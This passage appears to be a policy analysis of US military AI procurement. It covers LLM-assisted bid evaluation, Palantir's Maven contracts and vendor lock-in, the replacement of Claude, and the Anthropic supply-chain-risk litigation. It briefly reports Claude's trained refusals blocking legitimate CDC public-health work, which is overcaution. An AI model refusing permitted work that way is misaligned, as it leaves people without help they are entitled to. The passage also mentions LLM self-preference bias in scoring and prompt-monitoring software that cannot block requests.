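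The error alone is weak evidence of AI use. TRAX had told GAO that its proposal did mention "mirroring" once, in another section, so a human reader could have made the same mistake. GAO's ruling does not mention AI. GAO treated the error as harmless because the deciding official had not relied on it when he compared the bids. The complaint about the winner's strengths could matter more, since the official did rely on those strengths. The Army declined to comment on the lawsuit, which was still pending in August 2026.

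Neither GAO decision settles how far evaluators may rely on an LLM. David Timm, a lawyer at Burr & Forman, expects more protests but thinks bidders will struggle to prove their claims if agencies don't disclose their use of AI. Agencies could fix much of this problem by naming the tool and its tasks in the solicitation and keeping its output for GAO or a court to inspect.

### The case for AI in procurement

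AI could still make procurement faster and fairer. The agency in the Salient case received 11 bids, proposing between about 220,000 and 1.06 million labour hours for the same job. Its evaluators had to check whether each company's staffing matched its technical plan. Software could do a first comparison of all 11 bids in minutes and flag possible mismatches for staff to check.

AI could also make evaluations more consistent. GAO will uphold a protest if an agency credits one bidder with a strength and unreasonably ignores a nearly identical feature in a rival's bid. SmallGovCon's *GAO Sustains Protest Due to Agency’s Inadequate Documentation and Unequal Evaluation* describes a 2026 case that the Defense Intelligence Agency lost partly because it treated bidders unequally. An LLM could search every bid for passages similar to the one that earned the credit. It could also check each criticism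 against the bid, which might have caught the Army's mistake about TRAX, whether a person or a machine made it.

Software that compares records across offices could find two commands paying for the same licence, a supplier billing twice for one delivery, or supposedly rival bidders with the same bank account. Some of these matches will be innocent, so an official should investigate before accusing anyone. She can usually confirm or reject a match by checking the documents, so a false match is easier to catch than a biased judgement about which bid is better.

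An agency that also wants an LLM to judge quality can reduce the bias. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among models from five families reduced self-preference but did not remove it. Another study, cited by Żatuchin, cut self-preference by a third to a half by rewriting both answers in the same style. Agencies can also show the model each pair of bids in both orders. Before using a tool on live bids, an agency could have an LLM rewrite old human-written bids without changing their content, then compare the tool's scores for the two versions. If the rewritten bids score three points higher on average, officials should not let the tool decide a competition in which the lead is two points.

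## How contracts turn into dependence on a supplier

Fair evaluation does little to help a buyer who receives only one bid. When the Army bought MSS in May 2024, it solicited one bid and received one, according to the award notice in EnvZone's *Palantir’s Maven Smart System*. That was probably reasonable, since Palantir had already built the prototype. But at each renewal, more units use MSS and leaving it costs more, so the case for staying with Palantir gets stronger.

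Dependence on a supplier can end in lock-in, where switching costs keep a buyer with a supplier it would otherwise leave. These costs include money, time and any capability the force must go without while it changes over.

### The Maven contracts

Maher (2025), in *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*, reported that the Pentagon had added $795 million to the 2024 contract. This raised the contract's ceiling, although the title uses the word "spending". In DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025), an Army official said that "no acquisition decisions have been made" and that acting early would shorten the wait for licences later.

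The table also includes a separate contract, reported in GovCon Wire's *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion* (2024), and budget figures from two sources. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) gives figures for Mission Command Applications, the budget programme that funds MSS. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) gives combined figures for MSS and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle-management platform.

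| Period | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $480 million | Ceiling of the five-year MSS contract |
| September 2024 | $99.8 million | Separate five-year contract to extend MSS to all services |
| May 2025 | Nearly $1.3 billion | New ceiling of the May 2024 contract, with the same end date |
| Fiscal 2025 | Over $103 million | Planned spending on Mission Command Applications |
| Fiscal 2026 | Over $240 million | Planned spending on Mission Command Applications |
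| Fiscal 2027 | Over $2 billion | Request for Mission Command Applications, including over $1.5 billion to widen access to MSS |
| Fiscal 2027 | $2.3 billion | Request for MSS and the Joint Fires Network together |
| Fiscal 2028–31 | Over $1.9 billion a year | Planned requests for Mission Command Applications |

None of these amounts is a record of payments to Palantir. Mission Command Applications also funds cloud computing and other companies that build apps on MSS. The two totals for 2027 probably include much of the same money, so they shouldn't be added together.

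The 2027 request for the programme is still more than eight times the 2026 plan. It includes over $1.5 billion for one year of wider access to MSS, which exceeds the five-year ceiling of the 2024 contract. The Pentagon would need a higher ceiling or another contract to spend that much with Palantir, and Feinberg has already directed that MSS contracts move to the Army's much larger agreement with the company.

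Officials attributed the increase to MSS becoming a program of record, which Feinberg ordered in March 2026. The NGA's part of Maven had held that status since 2023, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract*. Feinberg wrote that the change would provide "stable funding and resourcing", Bloomberg Government reported. Stable funding helps a programme keep its engineers and plan ahead, but it also protects the supplier, because an official who wants to replace MSS now has to argue against a plan to request more than $1.9 billion a year until 2031.

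Congress can still refuse the money requested for 2027. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the request, Congress had passed neither the defence policy act nor the defence appropriations act for that year.

### The Army's enterprise agreement

On 31 July 2025 the Army signed an enterprise agreement with Palantir that allows up to $10 billion in spending over as long as ten years. It merged 15 prime contracts and 60 related ones (U.S. Army, 2025) and introduced volume discounts. Other parts of the Pentagon can also buy through it. The Army says it has not committed to spending any particular amount.

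The Army combined dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal, which an Army official described as buying software "a la carte" in Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (2025). The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said in Nextgov's *The Army’s giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* (2025) that the Army plans many more such agreements.

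There was again only one bid, according to EnvZone's *$10B Contract Transitions Palantir’s Existing Work Under Unified Army Agreement* (2025). A single bid is unsurprising for a contract that merged Palantir's existing work. Four months earlier, the Army had cancelled plans for a separate $10 billion software development contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025). The timing suggests a change of strategy, but it doesn't show that Palantir received work that other companies would have won.

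The agreement probably has its larger effect on competition in new purchases. An office with a new problem can order a Palantir product under existing terms, whereas buying from a rival may mean running a competition. Even a quick competition, such as the six-week one the Army ran to choose a supplier for its ammunition software, is slow compared with placing an order immediately.

### Where switching costs come from

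Even if a rival platform were as good as MSS and cheaper, engineers would have to reconnect a command's data before it could switch. At CENTCOM that would mean well over a hundred feeds, each of which needs software to read its format and someone to repair the link when it breaks. The 18th Airborne Corps struggled at first to keep even its one artillery link working.

Moving the stored records can be harder still because of the data model, the set of definitions a platform uses to organise information. It determines what counts as a unit or a target, which facts are recorded about each, and how they are linked. The government could own every record and still receive an export that had lost the links between a truck, the drone that filmed it and the analyst who confirmed it. Tools that users built inside MSS depend on the same definitions, so moving to another platform would mean rebuilding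 many of them.

Then the users need retraining. If all 100,000 took an eight-hour course, the length of the Army's standard one, the training would take 800,000 hours, or about 400 working years. The total could be lower, since many people rarely log in, or higher, since regular users take far longer than a day to become fluent. A command would also work more slowly during the change, which matters much more in a war than in peacetime.

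The rival's software also needs accreditation for each classified network. A newcomer can't show how its product performs on real classified data until officials accredit it, and they have little reason to accredit a product that nobody has bought.

Finally, retiring the older systems that MSS replaced saves money, but once a force has switched them off and the people who maintained them have moved on, it can't return to them while it looks for a new supplier.

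High switching costs are partly a sign that a product is useful. A platform with no data, no trained users and no tools would be easy to leave. The aim is to avoid switching costs that add nothing to the product's value, such as those created by a data format that only the supplier can read.

### How much more an incumbent can charge

Suppose a rival charges p dollars a year, the buyer needs the software for T more years, and switching costs S dollars in total. Leaving the incumbent costs pT + S. If the incumbent charges m dollars a year more than the rival, staying costs (p + m)T. Staying is cheaper as long as mT is less than S, so the most the incumbent can add is:

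m = S/T

In a hypothetical example, changing suppliers would cost an armed force $300 million, and the force needs the software for five more years. The current supplier can charge almost $60 million a year more than a rival ($300 million divided by five) and still be the cheaper choice. If the rival asks for $200 million a year, the current supplier can ask for almost $260 million.

The largest premium is higher when the planning period is shorter. It is $150 million a year with two years left and $30 million with ten. Officials who look only as far as the next renewal may therefore accept a price they would reject if planning for a decade. Program-of-record status encourages longer planning, which should help the Pentagon bargain, but it also brings more users and data connections, which raise the switching cost. If the planning period doubled to ten years but the switching cost tripled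 to $900 million, the largest premium would rise from $60 million to $90 million a year.

The formula gives an upper limit, but a supplier may charge less because it wants other contracts or fears angering Congress. A rival may also offer to pay part of the switching cost. Fixed prices and agreed discounts protect the buyer until renewal, though an incumbent can also use its position to fix faults more slowly or insist on stricter terms. The formula leaves out the risk that the new system fails, which during a war could easily outweigh any saving from switching. There is no public estimate of S for MSS, so outsiders cannot tell how large a premium Palantir could charge, or whether it charges one.

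### Replacing Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon had to remove one part of MSS, which provides rare evidence of what switching suppliers involves. In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products over six months. Hegseth then labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

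US forces were soon using Claude in the war with Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Stanley said in March it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to another model. The military kept using Claude in wartime after calling Anthropic a security risk, so it was clearly dependent on the product, at least for a while.

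"We were single-threaded on one vendor", Emil Michael said in a statement quoted by CSIS, and he said adding other models to classified systems took a lot of work. The Pentagon had other AI suppliers under contract, but a contract with a second company is little help in an emergency if that company's model isn't already running on the right network.

The replacement took just over seven months. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 percent of the work had moved and that everything in MSS had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

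In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. According to 정's Korean summary of the story, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), the Pentagon missed its late-August target because Claude was built into so many systems. The summary gives the delay as about two months, while Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) gives it as more than one month.

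Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, confirmed on 11 October that the Pentagon had replaced Claude. He listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can run on their own computers. He also claimed that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

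It is hard to check what the Pentagon lost. Sankar and Michael both praised the results, but Sankar sells the platform and Michael led the department's side of the change. Michael said that MSS users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. This may well be true, since models were improving quickly. But a newer model can seem better than an older one whichever company made it, so his remark doesn't show how the replacements compare with the Claude models the Pentagon could have had by September.

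One anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI website, which did not let them build agents or use AI inside an email inbox. The comparison therefore reflects how well each model fits into a person's work, as well as the model itself.

The direct costs must include engineers' time, new accreditations and repeated tests of every tool built around Claude, but the public accounts contain no total. A useful way to measure quality would be to run the old and new models on the same past reports and have analysts check which facts each one missed. Without that comparison, "no operational impact" may only mean that MSS kept running and nobody noticed a serious failure.

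The Pentagon could also keep using Claude while it prepared replacements, which might not be possible next time. If a supplier went bankrupt or cut off access overnight, the military would have to work without the model until it had switched to a replacement.

Replacing the platform would probably be much harder than replacing the model. The Pentagon needed seven months to replace Claude, even though an LLM takes in text and returns text, several companies sell close substitutes, and Palantir had already built the software that connects models to MSS. A new platform would also need the data connections, definitions and user-built tools that stayed in place when Claude was removed.

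### The case for consolidation

Defenders of large agreements can point to lower prices. The Army says its deal with Palantir removes the fees that resellers and prime contractors added to the software. The U.S. Army's *Smarter Acquisition* estimates that bulk buying could save up to $5.3 billion over the life of its first enterprise contracts. One large order plausibly costs less than 75 small ones, especially when some of those passed through a middleman.

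The size of a saving depends on what the Army compares it with. If a licence has a list price of $100 and the Army gets a 30 percent discount, it pays $70 and can report a saving of $30. If a rival would have charged $60, the Army has also overpaid by $10. It could discover the overpayment only through competition or detailed information about costs.

*The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) argues that Congress has made it harder for the government to get contractors' cost data. The defence act for fiscal 2026 raises from $2 million to $10 million the threshold at which contractors must provide certified cost data. It also exempts "nontraditional" defence contractors, a category that covers many technology firms. The changes may attract companies that dislike paperwork, but they weaken the government's negotiating position most when it has only one possible supplier.

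A shared platform also has military value. If the Marines and the Army use the same map, they can pass a warning about an incoming drone without translating it between two systems. Splitting MSS among five suppliers to create competition could bring back the retyping and delays that MSS removed. This is a good reason for common data and a common picture, but those don't necessarily require one company to control the platform.

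The replacement of Claude supports the claim that models on a shared platform are interchangeable. According to Stan, Sankar said that users who build AI applications can choose their own models. The Pentagon's budget would also pay for outside companies to develop apps on MSS. These arrangements protect the Pentagon from a weak model or a bad app, but each app that works only on MSS adds to the cost of leaving the platform. They also strengthen Palantir's bargaining position, since model developers have to compete for a place on its platform, which may have no rival.

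Toh also argues that because Palantir owns MSS and licenses it to the Army, the military has less reason to develop the skills to analyse intelligence itself or to understand the system's risks. This seems only partly right for MSS, since the NGA still develops vision models and soldiers build their own tools. But people can use a platform well without knowing how to run or repair it, and a buyer without those skills will also struggle to judge whether a rival's offer is realistic.

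### Remedies and their costs

An open interface is a published way for other software to exchange data with a platform. If every feed entered MSS through an open interface, a rival could connect to the same feeds without asking Palantir to write new code. The 18th Airborne Corps has shown this on a small scale by sending its artillery data to Palantir, Govini and Rune at the same time. But someone has to maintain the interface and protect it, because each connection gives an attacker another way in. A strict standard can also delay features that its designers didn't foresee.

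Data rights should cover the definitions, the links between records and the tools that government staff have built, as well as the raw records. A useful contract would let the government export all of these in a format that another company can read. According to Toh, the 2026 defence act requires intelligence agencies to draft model contract terms on data rights, interoperability and less reliance on proprietary information, but it doesn't require them to use those terms.

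Suppliers will charge for such rights, so a buyer needs to know what they are worth. In the earlier example, suppose open interfaces and good export rights cut the switching cost from $300 million to $100 million. The largest premium the incumbent could charge over five years then falls from $60 million to $20 million a year, so the rights could be worth up to $40 million a year. They are worth less if the incumbent would never have charged the full premium. They are also much cheaper to negotiate before the first contract than at renewal, when the supplier knows how hard it would be for the buyer to leave.

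The Pentagon's main response to the dispute over Claude is to use several models. Michael called relying on one model a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any company can fall behind its competitors. Each extra model needs accreditation and testing, and an instruction that works well with one may fail with another. Keeping four models ready for every task would probably be wasteful. A force could instead keep one tested substitute for each important task and regularly switch to it for a day to find problems before an emergency.

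Government-owned computing would reduce dependence on the companies that run data centres. The proposed AI Arsenal would pay for secure government data centres at several sites, equipped with AI chips and supercomputers. James Mazol, the senior Pentagon research official, said the department can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres. According to Harper, he described centres that the government would own and contractors would operate, with smaller units in containers for troops near the fighting.

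The Pentagon wants $46 billion for AI Arsenal over several years, about 20 times its 2027 request for MSS and the Joint Fires Network. The Department of War's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 1 of 2* (2026) lists $29.5 billion in procurement money for the project, all of it outside the ordinary annual budget. According to the department's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the money is part of a $350 billion request that depends on Congress passing a separate budget bill. Mazol said in September that the proposal was still before Congress.

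AI Arsenal would help most if the government also had models it could run without their makers' continued cooperation. An open-weight model on a government computer would keep working even if its developer objected or went out of business, though it might be less capable than the best commercial models. New data centres would do little to reduce dependence on MSS, because the Pentagon could run Palantir's software on its own computers and still be unable to replace it. The chips will also age quickly, and the government would have to pay to replace them.

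Congress has gone furthest in limiting dependence on weapons suppliers. Toh reports that SpaceX and other companies wanted to own parts of Golden Dome, a planned US missile-defence shield, and charge the Pentagon a subscription. The 2026 defence act appears to reject this arrangement. Section 1654 bars the defence secretary from relying on subscriptions or other recurring-fee services for interception by missile defences that physically destroy their targets. It also reserves targeting and launch decisions for federal employees and members of the armed forces.

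The ban makes sense for interceptors, because a payment dispute or a company's decision to switch off the service could leave a city undefended within minutes. However, it means the government has to pay for the equipment upfront and bear the cost if it becomes obsolete. Toh criticises the ban for not covering MSS. A force that finds targets through a subscription also depends on its supplier to keep the service running.

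Extending the ban to all targeting software would be costly, since the government would have to buy or write the code and hire engineers to keep it updated. A cheaper option is a contract that lets the force keep running the current version for a year or two after a dispute with the supplier or the supplier's bankruptcy, while a third party holds a copy of the source code. Government engineers would need to practise running that copy without the supplier's help beforehand, because the platform is too large to learn in the week the supplier leaves.

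## Who decides what a purchased model may be used for

A military can run a model on its own network and still disagree with the model's developer about what it may be used for. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over two banned uses of Claude led to two court rulings in 2026 that partly conflict. Much of the argument concerned how much practical control a supplier still has once its model runs on someone else's classified systems.

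### What a supplier can still control

By January 2026, Anthropic's contractual usage terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose a target and fire without a human decision. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes these terms. In it, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the bans and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. If an officer broke the terms, the company would probably find out only from a contractor or a news report.

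A model can be trained to refuse a prohibited task, so the restriction doesn't depend on someone noticing a breach. Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological or nuclear weapons, for example. Such training can also block legitimate work, because a question about how a pathogen spreads can look much the same whether it comes from a disease researcher or a would-be attacker. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

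The commercial version of Claude also has monitoring software that can sometimes intervene when it detects harmful activity. In Claude Gov, the version for national security users, the monitoring software records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores.

Updates give a supplier slower control. A deployed Claude model does not change, so Anthropic has to train a new model to alter its behaviour. The Pentagon and its cloud providers then test the new model and decide whether to install it. A customer can keep the old version indefinitely, but it will fall behind as other models improve. (Whether tests would catch a change that a supplier had hidden is a question of security.)

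A supplier's power to withdraw service depends on where the product runs. Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems, although it could stop supplying new models. A company that hosts a customer's data on its own computers can cut off services already in use, as Microsoft did to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025.

### What the state can do

The simplest way for the government to get the terms it wants is to refuse to buy without them. An any-lawful-use clause replaces the supplier's list of banned uses with the limits set by law. Unless the contract fixes the rules as they stood at signing, the permitted uses can expand if the law changes. For example, if Congress repealed a limit on surveillance, the Pentagon could use the model for the newly legal purpose without asking the supplier.

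The government can also exclude a supplier by designating it a supply chain risk. The only publicly reported use of the two relevant laws that Lawfare found before the Anthropic case was in September 2025. Exclusion is harsher than choosing a competitor because it can stop other contractors from using the supplier in their government work.

A third option is for the government to compel the supplier. In February 2026, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have meant declaring the company essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin thought this threat undermined Hegseth's later claim that the company was a danger. The two positions are hard to reconcile, though officials could argue that a product they depend on is dangerous because its maker might withhold it.

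In June 2026, the administration gained influence over models before their release. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, calls this arrangement a licensing system in practice.

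Early access is useful because officials can look for dangerous capabilities before the public gets a model. It could also affect negotiations over military use, because a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release has a reason to accept the Pentagon's terms, even if no official ever connects the two.

### From contract to designation

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. After 18 months of vetting, a Pentagon security agency cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects. In July 2025 the company signed its agreement with the CDAO. The two bans applied throughout, and Lin found no sign that the Pentagon saw them as a security risk at the time.

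That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on the internal website GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

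On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. By then the Pentagon and Anthropic were also disagreeing over a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Emil Michael, the undersecretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later appeal by the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that Anthropic suggested he had misunderstood. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei also told it that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

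Michael also complained that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage terms. Even so, the Pentagon had good reason to reject the idea, because a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone.

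Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump announced the ban on federal use at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then announced the designation in a post and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

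The formal determination came on 3 March, and Michael gave the reasoning for it in a four-page memo. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review designations under the newer law, so Anthropic sued both there and in California on 9 March.

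| | Older law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Possible reach | Pentagon contracts for national security systems | Potentially all federal contracts |
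| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin had already suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

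#### The California ruling

Lin held that the older law concerns covert acts such as hidden malicious code, and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The government's evidence had also weakened during the case. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from future updates. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, whose inner workings people cannot fully inspect, and its remaining argument was that it didn't trust Anthropic.

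Lin found that Hegseth had skipped the legal safeguards for such decisions. He was supposed to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters to congressional committees did not do so. Pentagon regulations also required a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, even though he was negotiating the contract at the time. An independent assessor could have told Hegseth that Anthropic had no means of switching off a deployed model.

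Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had acted without giving the company a fair chance to respond. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin objected to the penalties the Pentagon had added, but left it "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

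#### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in a majority opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" the design or operation of a product so as to "deny" or otherwise manipulate its function. The majority held that such manipulation does not require a bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted by Bot Mutiny).

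The majority then applied this reading to Claude. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The disagreement over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch", but the judges answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't keep using AI "trapped in amber".

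Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the law does not apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

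The wording gives each side some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the others don't require malice. But courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like the items before it, and the items here, sabotage and planted functions, are hostile acts. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress's own words show that it had different threats in mind.

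The majority's reading also covers many companies, because any supplier that trains its model to refuse some requests changes how the product works and denies the user some functions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, but that is equally true of the models that replaced Claude. The Secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. If courts rarely question those findings, however, he can largely choose which suppliers to exclude. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of their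 position.

#### Where the rulings conflict

Both courts can be right about the statutes, because the definitions differ. Before the D.C. Circuit ruled, the government argued that the California decision did not help Anthropic there because the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The D.C. Circuit agreed and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law.

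The majority and Lin disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The majority noted that Anthropic had advocated AI safety since its founding and that the Pentagon had still given it a contract and tried to expand the relationship. It concluded that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused an essential contract term, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin used similar reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion, noting that the two bans had been in place for years without trouble and that the threat of a designation came only after the argument became public.

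The timing cannot settle the question of motive, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the government's position in the same statement. The documents are more useful. Hegseth demanded access for every lawful purpose in his post, which supports the majority. Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which supports Lin. His friendly email on 4 March is also hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Both motives probably played a part. If so, the answer depends on how much weight a court gives to a secondary motive. Lin required the government to prove it would have acted the same way without Anthropic's public statements.

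The courts also differed on notice. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it received the determination, dated 3 March, only on 19 March. Lin held that the company should have had a chance to reply before the Pentagon acted. The D.C. Circuit majority thought a later chance was enough, because the Pentagon needed to move quickly and Hegseth had since considered Anthropic's objections and rejected them.

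#### The request for a rehearing

Claude remains excluded because the D.C. Circuit's ruling left one designation in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

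The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full D.C. Circuit had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the split panel and the conflict with Lin's ruling give the full court further reasons to take the case. Either side could later ask the Supreme Court to review it.

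### The terms that rivals accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The part of the agreement that OpenAI published allows use for all lawful purposes. It also says the company's models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

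OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons is narrower than Anthropic's ban. Anthropic's terms would have forbidden Claude from running an autonomous weapon even if the Pentagon's rules allowed it, while OpenAI's clause applies only where another rule already requires human control. OpenAI has said that its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so the clause would still have some force if the Pentagon later relaxed them.

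OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He was criticising a competitor that had just won the work his company was losing, so his judgement needs independent support. If the layer can block a request, it may restrain the Pentagon more than a written ban that nobody can enforce. But it could then count as manipulation under the D.C. Circuit's reading, as Claude's training did.

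Hegseth's January order requires the same any-lawful-use language in Pentagon AI contracts with Google and with SpaceX, which owns xAI. Both companies must accept at least that language, but the order doesn't show whether either negotiated extra limits or kept some control over what its model refuses.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees at a staff meeting in March that some of them might think one military strike was good and another bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." Techdirt quoted the remark from a partial transcript obtained by CNBC. A company can hold that view and still negotiate general limits in advance. A ban on all autonomous weapons, for example, does not require anyone at the company to judge a particular strike.

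### Should the law be the only limit?

The case for any-lawful-use clauses is mainly about democratic control. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the maker of a critical product "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Even if many people find Anthropic's two limits reasonable, another supplier might forbid the use of its model to defend a particular ally because its investors do business with that ally's enemy.

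This is a strong argument against letting suppliers add limits in the middle of an operation, but a weaker one against limits the buyer knew about when it signed. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two bans in 2025 and could have chosen another supplier at renewal. The bans had the force of a veto because the Pentagon depended on Claude. If it had a tested substitute on the same network, the main effect of one company's refusal would be a lost sale for that company.

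Thayer accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". Lin would agree, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. So there is little dispute that a company may refuse to sell, but they disagree about whether it may keep selling while forbidding some lawful uses.

The answer may differ for Anthropic's two bans. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare rests largely on the claim that Claude isn't reliable enough, like a manufacturer's limit on how much a crane can lift. The Pentagon could test that claim by measuring how often Claude mistakes a civilian truck for a military one. If Claude did badly, the limit would protect American troops as well as civilians, and if it did well, Anthropic would need a different reason for the ban. The ban on surveillance of citizens raises the question of how much surveillance a democracy should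 allow, which no test can settle. Congress has more right than a company to decide that, although the company can still decline to take part.

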